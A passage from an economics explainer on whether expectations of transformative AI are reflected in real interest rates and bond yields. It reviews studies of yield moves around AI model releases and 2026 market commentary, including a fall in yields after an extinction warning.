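Their evidence that growth expectations affect interest rates is modest. Across many countries, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in real rates, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. If the same relationship held when people expected 30% growth, real rates would rise hugely, but this is hard to check because no large economy has come close to growing that fast.

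Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". What people will be able to buy also matters. If AI leads to treatments for ageing that nobody can buy today, a woman might save more to afford them, however rich she expects to be. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, and that rapid growth might not reduce saving if people care only about having more than their neighbours, or are very unsure whether AI will make them richer or poorer. But people would have no reason to save for a future in which everyone is dead, even if they wanted new goods or more than their neighbours have.

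### What bonds have done since

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined US government bonds around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released new AI models. Long-term yields (the return investors get on a bond) fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. These yields should have risen if each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. A later version of the paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, reports that the movements were concentrated in longer-term bonds.

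Andrews and Farboodi conclude that the releases made investors expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. Bond prices can't show whether investors had "doom" or "bliss" in mind, because bond payments are of no use to people who are dead or already have everything they want. In their model, if growth expectations didn't change, the average release lowered the chance investors assigned to doom or bliss in a given year by 0.13 percentage points.

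Fifteen declines of that size would add up to about two percentage points a year. Investors must therefore have started with very high expectations, raised them again between releases, or had other reasons for buying bonds. Because there were only 15 dates, other news could also have had some influence.

Real rates have since risen, and in August *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that they had reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies. Chow and colleagues would predict this rise if investors had started to believe in AGI. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thinks an expected productivity boom may be part of the reason.

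But rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to belief in AGI. Robertson notes that AI companies and governments were selling more bonds, which pushes up yields because borrowers compete for savings. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a policymaker who expects AI to raise rates both by increasing investment and by leading households to save less because they expect higher wages. Only the effect on saving depends on what households believe about the future. In 许 (2026), *AI交易和高利率，下半年必须有一个先死？*, the strategist David Woo attributes the rise in US real yields that year mainly to strong economic data. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, argues that yields were still low for an economy in which incomes and spending were growing by about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation.

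Fear of AI may even lower rates. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the investment firm PIMCO, argues that AI could make people save more as a precaution for some years, even if it eventually speeds up growth. Something like this seems to have happened on 15 October 2026, five weeks after the extinction warning. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the 30-year US yield fell 0.10 percentage points that day to 5.43%, although two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. Fear of a weaker economy, unlike an expectation of dying by 2036, gave investors good reason to buy 30-year bonds.
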